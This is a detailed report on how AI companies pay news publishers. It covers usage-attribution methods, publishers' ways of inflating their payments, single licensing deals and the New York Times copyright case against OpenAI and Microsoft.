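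The best data on how replaceable news is comes from *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, by Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026). Several of them work at Microsoft, and they tested a prototype content marketplace, but they don't say that Microsoft's actual marketplace uses their method. They took 1,974 questions about the war between Iran and the United States that people asked a major search engine during one hour on June 28, 2026. Using a language model, they broke the articles behind the answers into short statements of fact or commentary, and combined statements with the same meaning into a single index entry. The index records who published each statement and when.

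On average, 35 publishers carried each news fact that appeared in an answer, and only 10.5 percent of these facts had a single publisher. Commentary was much harder to replace. An average of 5.6 publishers carried each piece, and 49.3 percent of pieces had only one. A war attracts far more coverage than a closed bridge, so local news is probably harder to replace than the news facts here. Still, Morrissey's argument seems to fit news facts fairly well and commentary much less well.

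This is awkward for investigative reporting, because an outlet earns less from a discovery when other journalists value it enough to repeat it. If the Gazette discovers why the city missed the crack and 34 other outlets repeat it, the Gazette's Shapley value for that fact falls from 8 to about 0.23.

Mobius and colleagues therefore tried paying only the first publisher of each statement. The share of the money going to 137 established outlets with large newsrooms rose from 42 percent under an equal split to between 46 and 50 percent, depending on how they handled missing publication times. One of these outlets saw its share rise from 0.62 to 4.70 percent. But more than a third of the publishers whose work appeared in the answers would have received nothing, which would give them little reason to join. The gain went entirely to American outlets, while the share of established outlets elsewhere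 fell slightly.

The first publisher also isn't always the one that did the work. If the Gazette and the Times investigate the crack independently and the Times publishes an hour earlier, the Times gets everything. The index can't distinguish this from one newspaper copying the other.

The result depends even more on which sources the calculation includes. Among the pages that the search engine fetched for a given answer, 86.2 percent of the statements seemed to have a single publisher, compared with 27.2 percent across the whole index. If 35 publishers report the same fact about the bridge and Copilot fetches only the Gazette's article, the Gazette gets 8 when the calculation covers the fetched pages and 0.23 when it covers everything published. In the first case, an easily replaceable article looks irreplaceable and the 34 other publishers get nothing, just because Copilot happened not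 to fetch their articles.

### What the calculation costs

An exact Shapley calculation requires an answer from every combination of sources. For eight sources, that means writing and grading 255 answers to a single question. For 20, the number is more than a million, which is too many to justify for an answer that earns 2 cents.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan reduce the number of combinations to test by grouping similar documents. If eight reviews fall into three groups, there are only seven combinations, and the reviews in each group split its credit equally. In their experiments, grouping matched the accuracy of standard sampling methods with far fewer test summaries. The savings would be smaller for sources that have little in common, because grouping them would distort their values.

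Patel and colleagues use an AI model to split the finished answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point, without rewriting the answer. They calculate each source's credit from these scores. If the Gazette supports a point with a score of 0.9 and the Times with 0.6, the two sources split the first 0.6 equally and the Gazette keeps the extra 0.3, so the Gazette gets 0.6 and the Times gets 0.3.

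The test covered 295 questions with six sources each. The method used less than 6 percent of the text processing that the full calculation needed. Its highest-ranked sources closely matched the ones people had marked as relevant, with an overlap score above 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is encouraging, and it shows that the method finds the right sources, but not that it sets the right payments for them. Its ranking of the sources agreed only moderately with the full calculation's ranking on MS MARCO, the messiest of the three question collections.

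The full calculation isn't a very reliable standard either. Patel and colleagues found that an AI grader gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that people would consider equivalent. If payments followed such scores, the Gazette might earn three times as much because the model phrased a sentence differently. Scoring one point at a time seems to help, but the order of the sources still affected the results, so the researchers shuffled them.

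With the index that Mobius and colleagues built, most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. The model cites entries in the index, and the system looks up who published each one. Because the model reads each repeated fact only once, its input was 54 percent smaller than the full articles. That figure doesn't count the work of building the index, which requires processing every new article whether or not anyone ever asks about it. This could be a good choice for a search engine that gets millions of questions a day, but a poor one for a small AI builder.

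The index will also contain mistakes, such as two different facts merged into one. Mobius and colleagues didn't measure the error rate, but when they deliberately added errors at random, at rates of up to 20 percent, the established outlets' gain from the first-publisher rule hardly changed. But if the model makes more mistakes on paywalled articles or on articles in languages other than English, some publishers would consistently lose money.

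### How publishers could inflate their payments

Every method gives publishers something to exploit. If Copilot pays 1 cent per page it fetches, the Gazette can split its investigation into five pages and hope to earn 5 cents. If Copilot pays per citation, the Gazette can ask it about the bridge and copy a phrase from the answer onto its own page. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment suggests that this would sometimes work, even if the page had nothing to do with the answer. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses game theory to model publishers that keep changing their documents to get cited, and examines whether their behavior stabilizes.

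When payments are based on Shapley values, a seller can increase its share by selling copies of its data under other names. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the example of two sellers with identical data, who each get half of the money. If one of them adds a second copy, it owns two of the three identical sources and gets two thirds. With ten copies, it would get ten elevenths. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a seller never loses by copying if each source adds less when there are already more sources. News articles usually meet that condition because they overlap.

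Removal has the opposite weakness. If the Gazette publishes its investigation twice, both copies earn nothing, because removing either one doesn't make Copilot's answer worse. A rival could also wipe out the Gazette's income without earning more itself. If the Times copies the Gazette's explanation of why the city missed the crack, the Gazette's 2 drops to 0, while the Times still gets 2 for the reopening date.

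A publisher can also gain, without copying anything, by splitting its data between false names. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) describe two sellers whose data is useless unless a buyer has both parts, so each gets half the payment. If one seller divides its part between two false names, all three sources are necessary and each gets a third, so that seller gets two thirds. They use this example to prove that no system can both pay exact Shapley values to every name on its list and prevent sellers from profiting by adding names.

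Their solution is to group suspiciously similar material and treat it as one source. In tests with copied and nearly copied training data, cheating sellers earned 1.74 times as much as honest ones without grouping and 0.96 times as much with it, so cheating no longer paid. The tests covered training rather than grounding, but grouping should also work for articles. It doesn't catch a seller that divides its material into parts with nothing in common, so the marketplace also has to know who owns each account.

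A marketplace has an advantage here because it signs a contract with everyone it pays, but it still has to decide what counts as one publisher. Mobius and colleagues argue that their index keeps publishers from earning more through duplication because it lists each fact only once. That works if the Gazette repeats a fact on ten of its own pages, but they identify publishers by web domain, so under an equal split a second domain earns a second share. If a chain ran the same report as the Gazette on 200 local sites, each with its own domain, it would get 200 of the 201 shares. Dividing the money among owners instead of domains would give the Gazette half.

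Paying the first publisher removes the reward for late copies but gives publishers a reason to fake publication times. In the Iran data, one specialized information site rose from 95th place under an equal split to fourth under the first-publisher rule. Mobius and colleagues don't think it broke the news. They suspect its recorded times were too early, perhaps because many pages gave only a date, which the crawler stored as midnight. A publisher could get the same result by backdating its articles, so a marketplace should rely on when it first saw an article rather than on the time printed on the page.

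### Whether a publisher can check the buyer's records

Ye and Yoganarasimhan think secrecy makes manipulation harder, because publishers can't easily exploit search software they don't understand. Mobius and colleagues think a market can't work unless publishers can check the measurements behind their payments. These aims conflict less than they appear to, because Microsoft could keep secret how Copilot selects articles and still show the Gazette every time Copilot used one of its articles.

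Current records may not be good enough even for that. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to cite nearly every page in their search logs. The researchers suspect that OpenAI left the uncited pages out of the logs. About 7 percent of the models' citations pointed to pages that didn't appear in the logs, although the models may have produced some from training data. A publisher that compared the logs with the answers would have found them mostly consistent but could still have missed many uses of its work.

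Strauss and colleagues recommend a standard record that follows each question from the search to the final citations and gives every page a permanent identifier. They note that software for this already exists. As with the SPUR coalition's standard, though, the AI company would write the record.

Removal and Shapley values are harder to check than simple counts. The Gazette can't see the instructions that Copilot gave its model or the other articles it fetched, and even Microsoft might get a different answer if it ran the same question again. The index is easier to check because the Gazette could look up its own facts, see who else had published them and dispute a wrong date. The Gazette would still have to trust Microsoft's count of the answers that used each fact.

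The Gazette could check part of this itself by using ordinary accounts to ask Copilot 1,000 questions about the bridge and saving the answers. If 400 of them cited the Gazette and Microsoft reported only 250 uses of those articles for the whole month, something would be wrong with the count. This check works only for visible citations and can't show the total number of uses. For that, publishers would need a contract that lets an independent auditor inspect a random sample of the AI company's original records, with users' personal details removed.

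## Single deals between publishers and AI companies

A large publisher can avoid most of these measurement problems by selling its work directly to an AI company for a guaranteed sum. Many publishers still do this, so the claim that they moved from single deals to marketplaces in 2026 is mostly wrong. All seven publishers that Microsoft named as marketplace partners in February also have at least one single deal, and the deals Apple announced on November 30 cover five of them.

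### The first deals

In July 2023, the Associated Press (AP) licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023). Neither company seems to have published the price. Rob Kelly, who keeps the log of AI licensing deals, puts the length at two years. In *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, published in his newsletter Media & the Machine, he wrote that AP reportedly also had the right to reset the deal if another publisher got better terms. This was sensible protection for an early seller, because nobody knew in 2023 what a news archive was worth to an AI company.

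News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI followed in May 2024. The commonly cited figure of $250 million includes cash and credits for using OpenAI's technology, but the split isn't public. News Corp kept its book publisher, HarperCollins, and Factiva, its database that draws on 30,000 sources, out of the deal. Kelly lists AP and News Corp among the companies that licensed their content for training.

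### What Anthropic, Meta and Apple bought in late 2026

| | Anthropic and AP | Meta and Condé Nast | Apple and 21 named publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | Live election data for Claude, with credit to AP | Undisclosed | Past and current reporting for Siri AI's answers, with links |
| Training | Not mentioned | Undisclosed | Not mentioned |
| Payment | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | By use, from a fixed pool |
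| Length | Undisclosed | Several years | Several years, according to reports of the talks |

Anthropic had been the last big AI company holding out against deals with publishers. As recently as August 2026, media executives said it believed fair use covered its use of publishers' content and had no plans to license any, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). On November 4, Adweek reported Anthropic's deal with the AP, citing two people familiar with it. Neither Anthropic nor the AP has commented publicly.

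Accounts of Adweek's report differ on what Anthropic bought. Ehsan describes it as polling data, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026) as election results. Results seem more likely, because Anthropic had said in October that its chatbot, Claude, would provide them live (The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026)). OpenAI also buys AP's vote counts, under a license that runs through the 2028 elections (ATDb's *Associated Press, OpenAI Strike Deal for Election Data* (2026), which summarizes a Variety report). ChatGPT displays these counts after polls close in the United States and Brazil (OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026)).

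If the data was vote counts, the deal is weak evidence of whether Anthropic will pay for journalism. Vote counts are facts, which copyright doesn't protect, so Anthropic was probably paying for speed and accuracy more than for permission. It could sign this deal and still argue that fair use covers the articles its crawler collects. 凤凰网's headline links the deal to websites that had blocked Anthropic's crawler. The blocking may have helped bring about the deal, but Anthropic would want a direct feed of a changing vote count even if every news site allowed its crawler.

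Even less is public about Meta's deal with Condé Nast, which owns *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive, mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people before leaving in early November. Condé Nast may have negotiated different terms, but the best guide to them is probably Meta's deal with People Inc., one of seven that Meta signed with publishers in December 2025. Jon Roberts of People Inc. called that deal a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", and told Digiday that his company's agreements with Meta and OpenAI include some training.

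Apple has released the most information. It named 21 publishers in its announcement, including AP, the BBC, the *Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, and said more would join. Siri AI, the new version of Apple's voice assistant, uses the publishers' past and current reporting in its answers and links to the sources. Apple didn't mention training or money. AP's statement, *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, gives no terms either.

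Apple pays publishers from a set pool of money according to how much Siri AI uses their content, two people familiar with the deals told The Information (*Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*). The size of the pool isn't public. When the talks became known in August, the headline of Katz (2026), *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content*, suggested that each deal might be worth more than $100 million, but iClarified's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI News Access [Report]* (2026) described a possible nine-figure budget for all the deals combined. If that budget were $100 million, an equal split among the 21 named publishers would give each less than $5 million, possibly spread over several years.

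As with the collective's fee, publishers who share a fixed pool earn less per use when total use rises. A guaranteed minimum would reduce this risk, but nobody has reported whether Apple offers one.

Apple's deals also show that a single buyer can offer publishers usage-based payment in its own contracts, without a marketplace. Microsoft presents this form of payment as one of the main attractions of its marketplace.

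### How the deals have changed

Kelly's log is the best public record of how licensing has changed. He started it in May 2024, after reading about News Corp's deal, and compiles it from press releases, company filings, earnings calls and news reports. By June 2026 he had recorded 91 deals, 24 of them signed by OpenAI, according to Media & the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). Only 48 involved news or journalism. The rest included music, images and video, so the log covers more than the publishers that might join Microsoft's marketplace.

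| Year | Announced or reported deals | Deals with attribution or live access |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 2 |
| 2024 | 28 | 11 |
| 2025 | Fewer than in 2024 | 18 |
| 2026 (Kelly's projection in June) | 36 | 34 |

A live-access deal lets the AI company keep fetching new material, which it needs for grounding. Kelly expected nearly all of 2026's deals to include live access or attribution, up from one in six in 2023. This fits the declining emphasis on training in his log, but some publishers, such as People Inc., sell live access in addition to training rights.

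Some publishers seem to have left training out of their deals. When *The Washington Post* announced its OpenAI deal in 2025, it described summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT and didn't mention training. John Monterubio, a lawyer quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *What the Washington Post's deal with OpenAI says about the future* (2025), said there was still a market for training, but expected more deals that send readers to publishers' sites.

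It is harder to say whether usage-based fees have replaced flat ones, because Kelly doesn't seem to have published a count for each year. When he had logged 44 deals, he wrote that most combined a fixed payment with a variable one. Axel Springer's early deal with OpenAI had a one-time payment for training and a larger annual fee. Mark Howard of *Time* said that some of its AI revenue was fixed and "a lot of it is variable". Neil Vogel described OpenAI's agreement with People Inc. as a lump sum, but an executive of People Inc.'s parent company said it also had a variable part.

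Usage-based fees were therefore common before Microsoft's marketplace was publicly known, and Meta was still signing flat-fee deals at the end of 2025. Apple's pool is a sign that payment by use is spreading, but the change is probably smaller than a full switch from flat fees.

### What a list of announced deals misses

JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. At that ratio, the 91 deals Kelly had logged by June would imply a total of roughly 4,600 to 9,200. This is one person's guess, and many of the private deals may be for material such as photographs or software data. But even a much lower ratio would make the public deals a poor sample, since a company is more likely to announce a deal with a famous newspaper than one with a small archive.

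The log also doesn't show how many deals are still in force. Companies announce new deals but rarely mention when one expires, so the total can keep growing even if the number of active deals falls. AP's first agreement with OpenAI should have run out in 2025 unless the two companies renewed it.

Kelly's payment estimates are less reliable than his counts of deals. In Media & the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*, he had payment estimates for only 16 of the first 34 deals. They averaged $24 million a year, so he multiplied that average by 34 and got about $817 million for the whole market in 2024. He acknowledged that the average might be too high, because AI companies may have begun with the biggest publishers and paid them the most. If the other 18 deals averaged $5 million, the total would be about $474 million. For some deals, he counted only the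 fixed payment, which would make the total too low.

Observers disagree about whether single deals are slowing. Kelly wrote in June that they were accelerating. By October, Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thought the big agreements were slowing. He cited a publishing executive who said talks with AI companies had nearly stopped, and Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed.

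Deals seem to have slowed in the summer of 2026, by Kelly's count. If he logged fewer than 28 deals for 2025, at least 24 of the 91 deals date from roughly the first half of 2026. The log then grew by only eight between June and late September. But Apple announced 21 partners in one day in November, nearly as many as Kelly counted for all of 2024.

AP, Condé Nast, People Inc. and USA Today Co. all had AI deals before they signed with Apple. The market may still be closed to publishers that haven't yet licensed content to an AI company, even while well-known publishers sign several deals.

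### Why a large publisher may prefer a single deal

Single deals appeal to publishers mainly because they guarantee money, while usage-based fees may bring in very little. Pachal cites research by the marketing software company AirOps, covering more than 548,000 pages, in which only about 15 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers. If an AI builder pays only for those pages, a publisher earns nothing from most retrievals.

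Licensing income is also unusually profitable, because the publisher has already paid for the reporting. OpenAI pays News Corp $50 million a year, which is a lot of money for a newspaper business and comes with almost no extra cost. Kelly calculated that the deal's full $250 million was about two and a half times News Corp's total net income over the previous five years, but this comparison makes the deal sound bigger than it was, since a huge loss in 2020 had wiped out most of the profits from the other four years. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, News Corp earned $215 million, more than four times what OpenAI pays it in a year.

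A publisher that negotiates its own contract can also get terms that a standard contract may not offer. News Corp withheld Factiva, which sells access to news and might lose customers if ChatGPT could use the same material. Other publishers have asked for reports on how the AI company uses their content, or for records of the questions that led to their articles. *Time* and *The Atlantic* got a chance to help shape AI products. Axios got OpenAI to pay for new newsrooms in four American cities as part of a three-year deal, according to Digiday.

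Kelly found that most single deals are non-exclusive, so People Inc. can sell to OpenAI, Meta and Apple and still offer the same articles in Microsoft's marketplace. A publisher with such deals can try a marketplace at little cost while keeping its existing business.

The biggest weakness of a single deal is that the buyer may not renew it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) argues that AI companies paid for the early deals from strategic budgets and investors' money, partly to signal to competitors. It concludes that such deals are unlikely to become regular income. OpenAI's return to AP for election data is some evidence against this, as are the new deals from Meta and Apple. But many of the large agreements from 2024 haven't ended yet, and their renewal prices will be a better test.

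### How the money compares

Public reports give a yearly value for a few single deals with news and magazine publishers. The figures for India come from the trade publication exchange4media, as reported by Tobitt.

| Publisher and buyer | Reported payment per year |
|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | About $50 million, including credits |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million |
| People Inc. and OpenAI | At least $16 million |
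| Bennett, Coleman and Co. (*The Times of India*) and OpenAI | About $5 million |
| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | About $3 million |

Including the $20 million to $25 million that Amazon pays *The New York Times*, these six deals are worth up to about $149 million a year. No comparable figure exists for Microsoft's marketplace, the Internet Licensing Collective's agreement with Yahoo, or Cloudflare's charges on crawlers. The best-paid known participant in Google's contribution pilot, which isn't a marketplace, earns a little over $1 million a year, less than half of what the Indian Express Group reportedly gets from OpenAI.

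Publishers that sell both through marketplaces and in single deals provide the most useful evidence for comparing the two. Microsoft paid USA Today Co. at most about $3.4 million in the second quarter. That would be $13.6 million over a year, about a quarter of the maximum News Corp can earn from Meta, and the true figure is probably much lower. People Inc. named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors to its $52.7 million of licensing revenue in the third quarter, according to Davies. If Microsoft's marketplace had brought in a similar amount, People Inc. would have had good reason to mention it.

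Single deals almost certainly still bring publishers far more money than marketplaces do, even with generous allowances for two differences that make the comparison a little unfair. A single deal can pay for training, decades of archives and a lower risk of being sued, while a marketplace sale may cover only the use of one article in one answer. Microsoft's marketplace was also less than a year old in December 2026.

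### Why small publishers seldom get an offer

The Harbor Gazette can't choose between these options, because no AI company has offered it a deal. One reason is the cost of negotiating. If the newspaper's articles are worth $10,000 a year to an AI company, and each side would spend $20,000 on lawyers to write the contract, a deal that could otherwise benefit both isn't worth making. The Reuters Institute notes that without some form of collective licensing, a few AI developers would have to sign hundreds of thousands of separate agreements.

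An AI company also loses little by ignoring any one small newspaper, especially after licensing larger ones, as OpenAI did with India's two largest newspaper groups. The Media Copilot's interview with Kelly describes a similar problem for medium-sized publishers: large ones have lawyers, small ones mostly want AI products to mention them, and those in between have neither advantage.

Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, thinks other publishers have drawn the wrong lesson from News Corp's deal with OpenAI. He told AdNews, in *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), that the deal was good business but an exception. A publisher that expects a similar offer might postpone cuts or new products while waiting for money that never comes.

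Local newspapers sometimes benefit from single deals, but usually because a large company owns them. Apple's announcement names *The Arizona Republic* and *The Indianapolis Star*, which are part of USA Today Co. If a chain bought the Gazette, Apple might start paying to use its articles in Siri AI, even if its reporting stayed the same. Another publisher's deal could even hurt the Gazette. If OpenAI had paid for an Axios newsroom in its city, the Gazette would have a new competitor for the same local stories.

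A smaller company can sometimes get good terms if it has unusual content. Curiosity Stream, which makes and streams documentaries, expected $19.6 million in AI licensing revenue for 2025, probably because of its 210,000 hours of factual video, according to Media & the Machine. The Gazette's 40 years of local archives are unusual too, but far fewer AI products need them.

A marketplace that pays $700 a year is still better for the Gazette than a single deal it can't get. The Gazette could also join the collective, which requires no negotiation, and hope that it attracts customers besides Yahoo. Some local publishers have gone to court instead. According to Tobitt, more than 30 American newspaper companies, which together own about 400 titles, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

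## Lawsuits and their effect on the price of a license

These lawsuits could change what the Harbor Gazette earns even if the paper never goes to court. An AI builder will pay more for a license if it expects to lose a lawsuit without one, so a ruling in one publisher's case can change the price for other publishers too.

### What a builder pays to avoid

A license gives an AI builder easier access to articles and protects it from being sued over them. The most it should be willing to pay is roughly:

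**value of easier access + (chance of being sued and losing × cost of losing)**

US courts can award damages for each work a company infringed, usually between $750 and $30,000, even if the owner can't prove a loss. If the company infringed willfully, the award can reach $150,000 per work. Suppose a builder wants to use 200 of the Gazette's articles, and easier access to them is worth $2,000. If it used them without a license and lost a lawsuit, it would owe $150,000 in damages for all 200 at $750 each, before legal fees.

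| Chance of being sued and losing | Expected cost | Most the builder should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| 10% | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| 50% | $75,000 | $77,000 |

If fair use clearly covers the copying, the Gazette can charge only for convenience.

The Gazette can claim these fixed sums only if it registered its articles with the US Copyright Office in time, which generally means before the copying began or within three months of publication. A small newspaper may not have registered, and would then have to prove its actual loss or the builder's profits from the copying. If it could prove only a missed license fee of $500, a 10 percent chance that the builder would lose would add just $50 to the price.

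### The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to build products that compete with it and sometimes repeat its work word for word. The *Times* says the companies are trying to "free-ride" on its investment in journalism, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). Other news publishers, including the *New York Daily News* and Ziff Davis, have brought similar claims. In April 2025, a dozen cases from publishers and authors went to one judge, Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

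On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers each asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial on points where the important facts aren't in dispute. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI is counting reproductions in the models' output rather than the articles that went into the models.

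OpenAI's figure works out to about one reproduction in 830,000 conversations. That is rare, but a billion conversations would still produce about 1,200. The figure doesn't include close paraphrases, or summaries that save readers a visit to the newspaper.

At the minimum of $750 each, damages for 10.8 million articles would total $8.1 billion. OpenAI disputes that damages should apply per article and challenges the ownership and registration of millions of the articles, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The number of works could matter more than any other number in the case, because US law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. If Judge Stein treated each day's newspaper as a single work, and the articles came from 100,000 issues (an invented number), the minimum would fall to $75 million.

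The two sides also disagree about whether publishers gave an implied license by putting articles online. The publishers say they didn't, because copyright isn't an "opt out" system, and that they objected anyway through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). This matters a lot to the Gazette, because if a court found an implied license, a newspaper that had never blocked a crawler might have no claim at all.

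On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. He doesn't seem to have ruled by early December 2026. He could rule for one side, rule for each side on different questions, or leave some questions to a jury, and whoever loses will almost certainly appeal. AI builders may therefore not know what the law allows for another year or more.

### The internal documents

In a filing made public on September 17, the publishers quote internal messages from OpenAI and Microsoft. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive" (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that using chatbots "has substituted" for visiting the original sources, Pachal reports. These remarks are probably the most useful to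 the publishers, because courts weigh whether a copy replaces the original in the market.

The most widely quoted remarks will probably matter less. They come from Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, who called the scraping perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". In a memo from early 2023 that Pachal quotes, Hecht predicted that millions of people would soon consider it an astonishing theft, which is a forecast of public opinion. Another document, in which Hecht suggested that the plan made "a complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'", is closer to a view of the law, but a judge doesn't have to defer to a scientist about what fair use means. *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns* (Moren, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica report for that remark.

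If a jury decided from the messages that the companies knew they were infringing, it could still award far more than $750 per work.

*Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that some of the new evidence concerns paywalls. According to Pachal, when a researcher described a way around the *Times*'s paywall, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice". OpenAI told the court in October that it did not bypass paywalls to collect its data. It also said it had filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist. Brockman's reply doesn't prove that OpenAI bypassed paywalls to get training data, since it may never have used the method for that purpose. The publishers also chose these quotations, and large parts of both sides' filings are still blacked out.

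### The Justice Department's statement

On September 1, the Justice Department sided with OpenAI on training in a 20-page statement of interest, a document in which the government gives its view on a private lawsuit. The department argued that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm".

The department also argued that if training required paid licenses, only the largest technology companies could afford them and would end up with an oligopoly, according to Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*. This is a reasonable worry about deals as expensive as News Corp's with OpenAI, but a much weaker objection to a fee based on a small share of revenue, like the one the Internet Licensing Collective charges. The department took "no position" on whether a licensing system would be feasible. Vivek Shah, chief executive of the plaintiff Ziff Davis,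 has called the department's argument muddled.

Its other main point was that American companies would be at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that don't consistently respect US copyright. That may be true, but the same argument would apply to almost any cost that US law puts on AI companies. A spokesperson for the *Times* replied that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" for the content their products depend on.

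The department does not extend its support to outputs that reconstruct and distribute an original work, and it conceded that such outputs may not be transformative. If a chatbot repeats most of the Gazette's bridge investigation, the department's statement offers little defense.

Stein doesn't have to follow the statement, though it could influence him. It's unclear how many others in the government agree with it. The statement surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, according to sources quoted in *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026). It departs from the position of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, whom President Trump has tried to fire.

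The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, distinguishes more sharply between training and answers. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation told the court in late October that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (C-Level, 2026) adds that Wikimedia wants chatbots to need permission for the second use. Wikimedia supports neither party, but it has an interest in the outcome because Wikipedia's open license requires credit, which Wikimedia could insist on more easily if AI companies needed a license for their answers.

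### The four factors

Courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use, and no single factor is decisive, according to Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in*. The same factors can lead to different rulings on training and on grounded answers.

| Factor | Training | Grounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Leans toward AI companies | Leans toward publishers |
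| Nature of the original | Leans slightly toward AI companies, because news is factual | The same |
| Amount copied | Disputed | Depends on how much the answer repeats |
| Effect on the market | Disputed | Leans toward publishers |

OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training has a transformative purpose because the models learn from articles instead of reproducing them. The publishers answer that the copying still serves to deliver news to readers. They also rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which requires a stronger justification when a copy serves much the same purpose as the original. They say the companies lack that justification because the companies' own experts admit that the models didn't need news articles to learn general skills.

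That admission may help the publishers in court but hurt them in a negotiation. If a model can learn just as well without news, an AI company that loses the case can stop training on news instead of buying a license.

Grounding is harder to call transformative, because the chatbot gives people news they would otherwise have read in the Gazette. The best comparison for AI companies is a search engine. In 2015, the appeals court above Stein's ruled that Google could scan books and show short snippets from them, partly because the snippets didn't replace the books. A chatbot's complete answer, however, may well replace a short news article.

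The second factor favors copying from factual works, however the company uses them. A column arguing that the mayor should resign would get somewhat more protection than the Gazette's bridge investigation.

On the third fair use factor, the companies copied whole articles for training, but very little of that text reaches users. In a 2025 case against Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, the trial judge considered how much material reached the public, not how much the company copied internally, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. Under that approach, the 24 reproductions give OpenAI a good argument that training is fair use. With grounding, a two-sentence answer is much easier to defend than one that follows the Gazette's article paragraph by paragraph.

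The fourth factor is the effect on the market. Training a model on the Gazette's work does not itself take readers away, but the Gazette can lose a reader each time a chatbot answers a question from one of its articles. The experiment in which Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks by 38 percent is good evidence that this happens, although it did not test ChatGPT or Copilot.

OpenAI argues that the publishers confuse these two uses. It says ChatGPT can discuss current news because it can browse the web, which is separate from training. This is a fair criticism of how the publishers use Turley's message, since he was writing about products. But it also implies that much of the competition with publishers comes from browsing.

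### Why licensing deals are evidence of harm

A publisher can lose license fees as well as readers. It is hard to say whether courts should count those fees, because the reasoning can be circular. The publisher has lost a fee only if the copying wasn't fair use, but the court is supposed to use the lost fee to decide whether the copying was fair use.

The appeals court that reviews Stein's rulings dealt with this in 1994, in a case about Texaco scientists who photocopied journal articles. It counted lost fees only from markets that already existed or were likely to develop. Publishers had by then set up a clearinghouse that sold photocopying licenses, so Texaco had an easy way to pay, and the court held this against the company.

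News publishers can now make a similar argument by pointing to dozens of deals with AI companies, the collective's license with Yahoo, and Microsoft's marketplace. This is awkward for Microsoft, which announced its marketplace on the principle that publishers deserve payment and seven months later, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*, told Stein's court that training on books and news is fair use.

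The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the marketplace sells grounding and that argument is about training. Microsoft could also say it pays for convenience, such as clean text from behind a paywall, not because it needs permission. The Supreme Court has held that asking for a license doesn't count against a fair use defense, since a company may just want to avoid a lawsuit.

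Each deal makes it a little harder to argue that no market for licenses exists. An AI company that buys one license may strengthen the case of every publisher it hasn't paid, which gives it a reason to buy few licenses or to describe them as payment for delivery of the content.

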